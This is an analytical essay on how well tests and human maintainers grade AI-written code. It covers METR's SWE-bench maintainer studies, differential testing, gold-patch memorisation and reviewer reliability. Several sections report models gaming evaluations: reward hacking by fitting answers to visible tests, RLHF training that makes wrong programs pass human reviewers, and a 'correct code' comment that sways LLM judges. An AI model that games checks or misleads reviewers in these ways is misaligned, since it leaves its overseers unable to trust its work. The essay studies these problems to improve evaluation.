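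Four passing answers are too few to establish a rate. If maintainers would accept half of all passing answers, about 6% of samples of four would contain no acceptable answer. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, who knew that an AI had written the code. They required tests and documentation, and these two projects are unusually strict about both.

### Four maintainers and 296 answers

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 gold patches, all for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one was from the testing tool pytest. The AI-written changes came from five models released in 2024 or 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude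 Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to something they would merge. METR told them to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the models to write any. This made the standard more lenient than the one in August.

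The maintainers often saw several models' answers to the same issue. METR spread these answers over separate rounds and found no sign that verdicts in later rounds were harsher or more lenient.

In the main analysis, METR counted every answer that failed SWE-bench's tests as rejected. The share of answers that maintainers accepted was on average 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. But maintainers also accepted only 68% of the gold patches, which their projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points.

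The two gaps are enough to work out the average rates behind them. Let s be the share of answers that passed the tests and m the share that maintainers accepted:

s − m = 34.9

s − m/0.68 = 24.2

This gives s ≈ 58% and m ≈ 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the answers that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing answers even after the adjustment, but the figure is closer to 42%.

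### Reasons for rejection

Some passing answers had only code quality problems, such as being verbose or not following the project's conventions. But maintainers rejected others for breaking unrelated code or not properly fixing the issue.

The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more core faults in its passing answers. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's answers barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although fewer of Opus 4's answers failed the tests and more had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

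Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the study as a fair contest between AI and people, or claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. METR objects to reading a benchmark score of 60% as the share of real issues that a model can resolve, but it doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

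A reviewer who requests changes may still accept a revised solution. Some press coverage missed this distinction. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that about half of the passing solutions "would never get merged".

### Weak evidence on trends

METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. The last column of the table shows how much faster test scores rose than acceptance rates, in points per year, with the standard error in brackets.

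| Answers compared | Gap (points) | Faster yearly rise in test scores |
|---|---|---|
| All, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| All, adjusted | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5, adjusted | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but the trend nearly disappears without GPT-5 and reverses in scikit-learn. METR calls the evidence for a trend only suggestive. The size of the gap is also uncertain. It was more than twice as large in pytest as in scikit-learn, but pytest had only one reviewer, so the difference could reflect the project's standards or that maintainer's own strictness.

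METR also expressed the gap as a difference in time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests graded its answers and eight minutes when the maintainers did. The exact ratio is unreliable because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but METR is confident that grading by tests gives a much longer horizon.

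### Answers that failed the tests

METR counted every answer that failed the tests as rejected, which assumes that the tests never wrongly reject an answer. It defends this assumption partly by citing OpenAI's 2024 screening of the tasks, but OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks that remained after that screening.

METR's other defence is a small check of 31 answers that had failed the tests and that maintainers had reviewed. The answers covered 27 issues, and METR found only one issue (3.7%) on which the tests had rejected a valid answer. The answers came from a pilot and a follow-up check, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

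About 42% of all answers failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of those, the unadjusted gap would shrink from 34.9 points to about 27, which is still large. Answers the tests wrongly rejected would account for nearly a quarter of the original gap.

### What dividing by 68% assumes

METR illustrates its adjustment with a model whose answers maintainers accept 34% of the time. Dividing by 68% turns this into 50%. To see what that assumes, let q be the share of answers that deserve acceptance, g the probability that a maintainer accepts a deserving answer, and b the probability that they accept an undeserving one. The raw acceptance rate is then

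m = qg + (1 − q)b

This is the formula for a benchmark's observed score, with a maintainer in place of the tests. Solving it for q gives

q = (m − b) / (g − b)

METR's calculation sets g to 0.68 and b to zero, so q = 0.34/0.68 = 50%. If maintainers instead accept a tenth of the undeserving answers, b is 0.10 and q = (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%.

A b of exactly zero is hard to defend. METR makes the adjustment to allow for noise in maintainers' decisions, but noise that leads them to reject good changes should sometimes lead them to accept bad ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes by coding agents that maintainers had merged. Nine of them either gave no significant speedup on the main workload or slowed it down. This doesn't give a value for b, the share of bad fixes that maintainers accept, because the paper examined only accepted fixes. It does show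 that b isn't zero, at least for performance work, where a reviewer can't judge the result without measuring it.

For the main analysis in METR's study, maintainers reviewed only answers that had passed the tests, so the correction should apply to those answers. Maintainers accepted 39% of them, and the correction raises that to 58% if b is 0 or 51% if b is 0.1. The 51% figure is closer to METR's "roughly half" than METR's own adjusted figure is.

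METR's calculation also assumes that maintainers would accept a deserving AI-written answer as often as they accepted gold patches. Whether that is reasonable depends on why they rejected so many gold patches, which could have been for several reasons besides noise.

The maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change. METR told them that the changes had passed tests, but they couldn't see the results or run their usual checks. A maintainer who would normally leave formatting to a tool might have requested changes as a precaution. The missing checks should affect AI-written answers and gold patches in much the same way, and if so, dividing by 68% is a fair correction.

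The age of the issues could also have affected the maintainers' decisions. They had to judge each fix against code that their project had since replaced, and they may have known that the project later solved the problem differently. If they no longer wanted any fix of that kind, they would have rejected both the gold patch and the model's answer, and the division would again be fair.

Adjusting the 34% in METR's example to 50% is less fair if the project's standards have risen. Suppose one gold patch in five no longer meets the standard, and maintainers accept 85% of patches that meet it. They would then accept 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% of gold patches. But g should be 0.85 for an answer that meets today's standard, so the 34% would become only 40%, even with b at zero. The 40% measures answers against what the project would merge now, rather than what it once merged, as METR's 50% does.

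Recognition could instead have raised the acceptance rate, if maintainers accepted gold patches because they remembered them from the project's history. The rate for unfamiliar patches of the same quality would then be below 68%, and the adjusted gap would be smaller.

The 68% is also a rough estimate, since it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. With the averages above, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the baseline were 54% and about 29 points if it were 80%.

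None of these objections removes the gap, and neither did a looser pass mark. Maintainers rated the average gold patch as 90% of the way to something they would merge, so many of their complaints must have been about final details. METR therefore recalculated the scores, passing every answer that passed the tests and got a rating above 80% from maintainers. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

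To find out how much noise affected the 68% acceptance rate, METR could ask maintainers to review changes that their project had merged in the past few months, with the results of the usual automated checks attached. Maintainers would be less likely to recognise changes they had not worked on. An acceptance rate near 95% would mean that most of the original rejections came from old issues, changed standards and missing checks. A rate near 68% would mean that maintainers of the same project often disagree about what to merge.

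### Why the source had to be hidden

The gap would be hard to interpret if the maintainers had known which changes came from a model. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept a revision without further explanation once it had passed its automated checks. They were less willing to accept AI-written revisions for all eight types of change. The difference was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour. For refactors, 146 respondents rated the AI's revision lower than a person's and 21 rated it higher.

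This survey measured what people expected to do rather than what they did. Some extra caution may be sensible if AI-written code tends to have different faults, but in an experiment that caution would lower acceptance rates whatever the code contained. To prevent this, METR hid whether an AI wrote the code, though it acknowledges that maintainers may have guessed from the style.

### Tests that separate an answer from the gold patch

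A maintainer's rejection doesn't include an input on which the code fails. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for such inputs. They examined 877 answers that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, from the agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

The researchers first ran all of each project's tests, not only the ones that SWE-bench uses. This exposed faults in 68 answers (7.8%), which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

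They then used differential testing, with a tool they call PatchDiff, to compare each answer with its gold patch:

1. PatchDiff skips the answer if it is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to code that either patch changed. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the changed code.
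3. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. If the tests fail with both, the model gets two chances to repair them.
4. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 answers, or 29.6%. The true share could be higher, because the tool used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. On the 133 answers that two general-purpose test generators could handle, PatchDiff found differences in 56 and the generators found none.

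A difference in behaviour doesn't make an answer wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 from the issue, the tests and the code. One researcher did most of the judging and discussed unclear cases with another, so the study gives no measure of agreement.

Two of the four correct answers differed from the gold patch only because it contained changes unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff had used invalid inputs, for which no particular behaviour was required.

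The answers were more likely to do too much than too little, as one would expect when the tests were written for a reference. In 21 of the 77 cases, the answer differed because the model added something absent from the gold patch, and in four because it left something out. Most of the rest handled the same behaviour slightly differently.

### An incorrect answer: sympy-22714

SymPy lets users turn off automatic simplification, so that an expression like 1 + 1 stays as written. A user reported that with simplification off, creating the two-dimensional point (1, 2) failed with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even though both coordinates are real.

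SymPy checks for imaginary coordinates by calling `im(a)`, which returns the imaginary part of a coordinate, and raises the error if the result counts as true. The imaginary part of 1 is 0, which counts as false. But with simplification off, `im(1)` stays an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so SymPy rejected every point with ordinary numerical coordinates.

The gold patch keeps the check but changes it to test whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's answer skips the check whenever simplification is off. Both fix the reported case and pass SWE-bench's tests.

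PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with the coordinates i and 1, with simplification off. The gold patch raises the error, but CodeStory's version creates the invalid point, which breaks a safeguard that worked before. The user had complained only that SymPy rejected valid points.

A careful reviewer could have found this without the test, but would have needed to look up how `im` behaves when simplification is off. With the test, they only have to decide whether a point may have an imaginary coordinate. The test can also go into the benchmark.

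### An undecidable answer: matplotlib-25311

The plotting library Matplotlib lets users save a figure to a file and load it later, a process called pickling in Python. A user reported that pickling failed with the error "cannot pickle FigureCanvasQTAgg object". Python can't save this object, the canvas that draws the figure on the screen.

CodeStory's answer removes the reference to the canvas before saving and leaves that reference empty after loading. The gold patch doesn't store the canvas and looks it up whenever the code needs it, so the canvas is still available after loading. A test that uses the canvas after loading would pass with the gold patch and fail with CodeStory's answer.

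The only request in the issue is to get rid of the error. Removing a part that can't be saved is common practice, and Wang and colleagues found no requirement that the canvas be available afterwards, so they left the case undecided. A Matplotlib maintainer might know that other code relies on the canvas after loading, and would then reject the answer with good reason. But that reason would come from knowing the project, and a model could find it only by searching the code.

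### Models released since

These studies all used models that are now out of date. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, while the five models in METR's March study averaged about 58%. The best models now fail so rarely that the tests hardly distinguish between them, and maintainers' verdicts would be more informative.

Nobody seems to have repeated the maintainer study with 2026 models. METR's *Notes*, which has entries up to November 2026, lists no follow-up. Cognition has not published such a study for FrontierCode either.

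*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, concluded from METR's old acceptance rates that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It left out one model at a time and predicted that model's rate from the others, and a constant rate predicted better than a rising line. But the typical prediction errors were 10 points for the constant and about 11 for the line, and there were only five models. With so little data, a constant can easily predict better even if the true rate is rising, because the slope of the line depends heavily on which model is left out. The result also doesn't cover later models, as the post acknowledges.

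A replication would need new issues, because a model could narrow the gap by reproducing a memorised gold patch rather than by writing better code. It should also show maintainers the results of their usual automated checks and have at least two maintainers review each answer.

### Three sources of the gap

A maintainer can reject a passing answer because it behaves wrongly in a way the tests missed, because they object to something other than its behaviour, or because the question left a choice open and they would have chosen differently. METR's categories don't fully separate these reasons. A maintainer who rejected the Matplotlib answer because the canvas was missing would probably have called that a core fault, even though the issue never asked for the canvas.

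Wrong behaviour probably accounts for a substantial part of the gap. Wang and colleagues estimate from their sample that 11% of passing answers were incorrect. In *SWE-ABS*, stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing answers (20%) from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard and lowered the best agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. If those rates held in METR's sample, wrong behaviour would explain between a quarter and a half of the 42% of passing answers that maintainers would not merge after the adjustment. This comparison is rough because the studies covered different models and projects.

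The higher figure probably includes some answers whose correctness is debatable. One of *SWE-ABS*'s examples is a Django task to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. 25 passing answers don't, so they would fail if the password were stored as a number, and *SWE-ABS* counts them all as wrong. But its summary of the issue doesn't mention numerical passwords, so these answers arguably did what the question asked.

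To settle a dispute about behaviour, the person who calls an answer wrong should provide an input on which it fails and identify the sentence in the question, or the existing behaviour, that the answer violates. Both exist for the SymPy answer. For the Django answers there is such an input, but someone still has to show that Django supported numerical passwords before the change or promised to. If a reviewer can't provide both after a reasonable search, the answer should not count as wrong, even if the reviewer dislikes it.

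Running the code can't resolve objections to its quality. In METR's 2025 study, for example, the core code of the string-slicing function worked, but nobody wanted to merge it as it stood. Once someone else had confirmed that such answers behaved correctly, several maintainers of the same project could review them separately. If the maintainers split evenly over the duplicated character count, the objection would be a matter of taste. If nearly all of them objected, avoiding the duplication would be a project standard, which a benchmark could include in its instructions and rubric.

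It would also help to measure how much work it takes to resolve these objections. Researchers could pass the maintainers' comments to the model, let it revise each answer once, and record how many revisions the maintainers accepted and how much time they spent. METR suggests a similar study that would compare how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change. If one round of comments fixed most of the quality problems, those problems would matter little to a developer who reviews every change anyway, but much more to someone who wanted to merge the model's code without reading it.

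When a question doesn't specify the correct behaviour, adding tests or reviewers won't settle whether an answer is right. Another answer in METR's 2025 study added a function that calls a given piece of code on each element of an array. It skipped empty positions and returned the array afterwards, whereas the human version did not skip them and returned nothing. METR's reviewer could not tell from the instructions which behaviour was right in either case, and the tests covered neither.

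The project's owners have to make these choices, and they should do so before they see any answers, so that the verdict doesn't depend on which model's version they like. If they decide that the Matplotlib canvas must still be available after loading, the benchmark question should include that requirement, and the models should get another attempt. If they decide it doesn't matter, the tests have to accept both versions, and a reviewer shouldn't reject either one because of it.

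These decisions could change the scores more than the errors that Wang and colleagues confirmed. They extrapolated from the 22 incorrect answers in their sample and added 23 answers that had failed the projects' full tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged. The total is about 97 wrong answers among the agents' 1,500 attempts, which would inflate the scores by about 6.5 points. Their abstract gives 6.2 points and the body of the paper gives 6.4. If project owners decided all 51 open cases against the models, the same calculation would give 18 points.

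## Which method is more easily misled?

Most of the grading errors described so far were accidents: a test missed a case, or a reviewer overlooked a requirement. Such errors matter more when something selects answers for passing. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the question is so hard that only 1% of its answers are right, and the model keeps trying until one passes, the accepted answer is wrong 83% of the time:

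(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 0.83

The arithmetic is the same whether the grader is a person or a set of tests. Training can have a similar effect, because it makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well before, whether or not they were correct.

### Ten minutes with a wrong program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. For the programming part, they used a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, and problems from APPS, a collection averaging 34 tests per problem.

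The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they imitated a reviewer. Reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest APPS tests for the problem.

Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own inputs, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers counted a program as right if it passed all its APPS tests.

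| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that reviewers accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the training, the model had hardly improved at solving the problems, but reviewers approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs. They were just as careful with the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. But wrong programs from before the training typically failed the reviewer's first test, while those from after it could pass all three to five tests. The later programs were also harder to read, which pushed reviewers to rely on their tests.

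A reviewer who runs a program on a few easy inputs is doing a small reference check, with their own idea of the right output as the reference. Like any small set of tests, this check can miss errors. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing every APPS test. The model got better at the problems, and its wrong programs misled reviewers far less often.

The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten reviewers. Nine of them made more mistakes on the later programs, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

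In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more basic objection. They found that the training code cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. A model can't learn to solve a problem it sees only part of, and the tight limit may encourage dense code that is hard to review. They fixed similar faults in the question-answering half of the original study and trained a newer model, whose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the programming half or use human reviewers.

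Their objection weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but not the finding that students who could run the code still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs in the review sessions.

### Reviewers with a machine critic

One possible remedy is to give reviewers help from another model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors planted subtle bugs in Python code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, which they could run. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer.

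Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They don't claim that the contractors represent the best human reviewers.

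In one example, the question asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer checks only that the path begins with those characters, so it would also open `/safedir-old/passwords`, which is outside the folder. The answer would pass a test that tried to open a file in an unrelated folder, and a reviewer could easily read the check as correct. CriticGPT caught the flaw, but in the same critique it overstated other issues, such as the function opening files only for reading.

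Critiques that make more claims catch more bugs, but they also contain more false alarms and trivial complaints. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone but had more false alarms, though fewer than CriticGPT's.

The best balance between false alarms and missed bugs depends on how much harm each does. If dismissing a false alarm takes five minutes and a missed bug wastes eight hours, catching one extra bug is worth 95 false alarms. Far fewer would be acceptable in a benchmark that counts each false alarm as a rejection.

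The critics did not significantly help reviewers on hard competition problems. Reviewers saw one correct and one incorrect program and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct programs, and the critics couldn't spot the bugs in the incorrect ones.

### What developers miss in newer experiments

If experts write and audit the checks, they also have to recognise faulty ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Each programmer saw ten HumanEval functions, each with an assertion about what it should return, and judged whether the assertions were correct.

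The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases. One incorrect assertion concerns a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it would reject a function that correctly returned True for the list [2.0, 2.0].

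At these rates, a single reviewer's approval adds little. If 10% of the assertions in a set are wrong, the share among those a reviewer approves is

(0.10 × 0.51) / (0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.74) ≈ 7%

and the reviewer would also have thrown out about a quarter of the good ones. But the participants had only about five minutes for each assertion, and the researchers chose functions for which older OpenAI models had written at least one wrong assertion. An auditor with more time, who tried to break each check by running it, should do better.

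Plain-English explanations of the assertions did not help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and made people more confident than no explanation. Similarly, Kabir and colleagues found in 2023 that readers overlooked errors in well-written answers.

Newer AI reviewers catch many more bugs than earlier ones. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects that each introduced a known bug. The best reviewing agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. The best score five months earlier was 47.7%.

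In half of the cases, people found the bug only after the change had been merged. The agent caught 64.2% of those bugs, but this doesn't show that it is a better reviewer than a person, because the researchers chose these cases because the original human review had missed the bug. In the other half, human reviewers had caught every bug before the merge, and the agent missed about a fifth of them. The score also doesn't account for false alarms. On private industrial code, which the models can't have seen in training, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because the bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project.

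Such an agent may not make the human reviewer better. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but did not increase the number of serious issues they found. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and saved them no time.

There is less evidence on running code. Wen's students could run the programs and still accepted many wrong ones, but the study had no comparison group that could only read. Looking at the output isn't a reliable safeguard either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that earlier studies of AI-written data analyses disagree. One found that inspecting the data by eye exposed errors, and another found that it made people overconfident in wrong results. How much running the code helps probably depends on the input. Someone who tests the `/safedir` function by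 opening a file in an unrelated folder learns little about it, however carefully they look at the result.

### Labels and comments

Details that have no effect on how the code runs can also influence reviewers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. They rated code slightly lower for quality, readability and security when the label gave its author a junior title. A note that the author had used AI made no measurable difference, perhaps because nearly all of these engineers used AI themselves. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but some participants left no comments even on those, so the researchers began requiring a comment partway through the experiment.

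A language model that replaces the human reviewer can also be misled. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked models to judge programs before and after superficial edits. GPT-4o, which is now old, accepted 37% of wrong Python programs. Adding a comment saying "correct code" at the top raised this to 49%. Telling the models to write test cases before judging did not solve the problem.

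A test that only runs the program ignores such comments, but a model can mislead a fixed set of tests in other ways.

### Remembered gold patches

A model that saw the gold patch in training may be able to reproduce it. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which also found the flawed tests described earlier, checked for this. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and a judge model rated how much they revealed.

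All three models had memorised at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one gold patch from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from another gold patch, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to give details of the patch, including line numbers. GPT-5 could see the gold patches while questioning the models, so a second judge checked that it had not given the solutions away in the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so the audit doesn't show how much of the benchmark each model had memorised.

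The effect on scores is clearest where a test is unfair. The hidden tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, but the description doesn't ask for it. A programmer working from the description would have almost no chance of choosing that name. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

The problem went beyond this case. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses or easier than the reviewers thought, so memorized solutions added at most 6.2 points through these tasks.

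Suppose two models each write good answers to 400 of the 500 tasks, but the tests for 50 of those 400 unfairly require a name that the task doesn't state. One model has memorized the names, so it passes all 400 and scores 80%. The other hasn't, so it passes only 350 and scores 70%, although its answers are just as good.

Expert reviewers who judged both sets of answers against the questions would score the models equally. But memorized answers can mislead them too. If a model reproduces a gold patch for a problem it couldn't otherwise have solved, a maintainer would still be right to accept the patch. But reviewers would be wrong to infer that the model could fix a new bug of the same difficulty.

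### Answers fitted to the tests

An answer can also pass the tests without doing what the question asks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far results on visible tests overstate a program's quality. Coding agents built 30 systems from scratch, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features as a user would. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or filtering alone, and a hidden one would use both in one query.

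Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Among the worst runs, the gap grew with the size of the system. It was smaller for more capable models but did not disappear.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent optimised for the tests at the expense of the real goal. That label is too broad, because although some agents did exploit the tests deliberately, a program whose features work separately but fail together may just be unfinished. Either way, a developer who relies on the visible tests sees a program pass when it doesn't work.

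*EvilGenie* (2025) found that all three commercial coding agents it examined produced some answers fitted to the tests, even on unambiguous problems, so unclear questions don't fully explain this behavior.

Tests are much harder to game when they are hidden from the agent. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests to contradict the question, so any answer that passed had to violate the specification. Hiding the tests reduced such passes to nearly zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, fair tasks because they lost useful feedback. SWE-bench and DeepSWE already hide the tests that decide the grade, so SpecBench's gap is a reason for caution about the tests developers give their agents, but it doesn't estimate the error in those two benchmarks.

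### Why a predictable weakness matters

A fixed check, such as comparison with a reference implementation, misses the same errors every time it runs. If a model produces a wrong answer that passes, similar answers will also get full marks, and training can reinforce the habit. A reviewer who misses an error because they are tired rewards it much less consistently.

But reviewers also have predictable weaknesses. The students in Wen's study mostly tried a few simple inputs, so a model that had learned to pass two easy tests could often satisfy the students too. Adding more reviewers with the same habit would not have helped much, but adding one who tried a long list or a large number might have.

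The methods differ most in how easily their mistakes can be corrected. Once someone adds a missing test, they can regrade every stored answer, as Siddeeq and colleagues did with CodeAssay. A reviewer's lapse is harder to correct. A verdict of "accept" doesn't record which lines the reviewer skipped or which inputs they never tried, so someone has to read all the earlier answers again.

Still, being able to inspect and reproduce a fault is little help until someone finds it. HumanEval came out in 2021 with a faulty date function, which Liu and colleagues reported in 2023.

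The error rates above can't show which method is misled more often. Wen's 29.6% and 47.9% are shares of wrong programs that reviewers accepted. The 15% that Yao and colleagues found for SWE-Bench Pro is the share of passing answers that were wrong, which would change with the number of wrong answers submitted even if the tests stayed the same. Wen's study also used tests to decide which programs were wrong, so it could not have detected errors in the tests.

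On this evidence, a wrong answer to a question about a short, well-defined function is more likely to get past a hurried reviewer than a large set of good tests. A small or public set of tests is a poor safeguard against a model that has trained on it. For a large change to a real project, it is hard to say which method is more easily misled.

### Private tasks and recorded evidence

Defenders of reference checking respond to memorisation by keeping tasks private, since a model can't have memorised a gold patch that was never public. OpenAI recommends investing in privately written benchmarks, and Cognition doesn't publish the FrontierCode tasks. Testing a model through its maker's service discloses the question to the maker, but graders can keep the gold patch and hidden tests on their own machines.

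Keeping a task private doesn't make an unfair test fair. A model that faces a test for `edit_only` would almost always fail, because it would have no public patch to remember. The fault would at least be easier to find, since a task that every model fails is an obvious candidate for an audit, but outsiders couldn't do the audit.

Requiring reviewers to cite a failing input, as suggested above for disputes about behaviour, guards against false rejections. It does not stop reviewers from accepting wrong programs, as they did in Wen's study, because a reviewer who has found no fault has no failing input to cite.

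Acceptances need a different rule. The reviewer could list the inputs they tried, the result they expected for each, and the parts of the code they did not check. A second reviewer would then see at once if, for example, every list tried as input had fewer than ten elements, and could try a longer one. The inputs could also go into the test set so that later answers are tested on them too.

Reviewers can also catch code that passes the tests without making a real attempt at the problem. Some evidence for this comes from Zhong and colleagues' study, in which language models acting as monitors detected 86% to 89% of the answers fitted to the tests on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on changes to larger projects. Human readers would probably struggle more with the larger projects too.

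### Planting known faults

The two methods could be compared directly by planting known faults in sound answers and giving the same answers to both kinds of grader. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments that tested AI reviewers with planted bugs. Each experiment used five Python functions with one bug apiece, and detection ranged from 0% to 100%. The reviewers missed bugs that broke unstated conventions, because the code looked sound to a reviewer who didn't know them. Each planted fault should therefore violate something in the question or the project, so that the experiment doesn't measure how well graders guess.

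Researchers could take 200 answers that several experts had examined at length and judged correct, and plant one fault in half of them. Some faults should be easy to see but hard to trigger, like the `/safedir` check, and others should be hard to see but easy to trigger, like a sorting routine that fails only on long lists. The people writing the tests would work from the question and the reference implementation, without knowing the faults. Researchers would randomly give each reviewer ten minutes or an hour, and would also randomize whether the reviewer could run the code and whether they had an AI critic.

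The 100 sound answers matter as much as the faulty ones, because a grader that rejected everything would catch every fault. With 100 faulty answers per group, a difference as large as the one Wen reported, 30% versus 48% accepted, would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 700 faulty answers per group.

Planted faults may not resemble a model's own mistakes. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs they planted were more severe and harder to spot than bugs people had already caught in ChatGPT's code, though this comparison leaves out the bugs that everyone had missed. The experiment should therefore include some wrong answers that models wrote unaided and whose faults people discovered only later, when using the code.

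This would measure how well each method catches plausible mistakes, but not how well it grades a model that has learned to score well. To test that, researchers would train one copy of a model on the test results and another on the reviewers' verdicts, then have both methods grade new answers from each. Collecting real verdicts would be slow. Wen's programming model trained on 2,165 problems, and reviewing only its first attempt at each, for ten minutes apiece, would take about 360 hours.

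If training a model on one method's verdicts made only that method accept more wrong answers, checking with the other method would catch many of them. But Wen's result suggests that both methods might accept more wrong answers when reviewers rely on a few easy tests. Combining the methods would then give less protection than their separate error rates imply.
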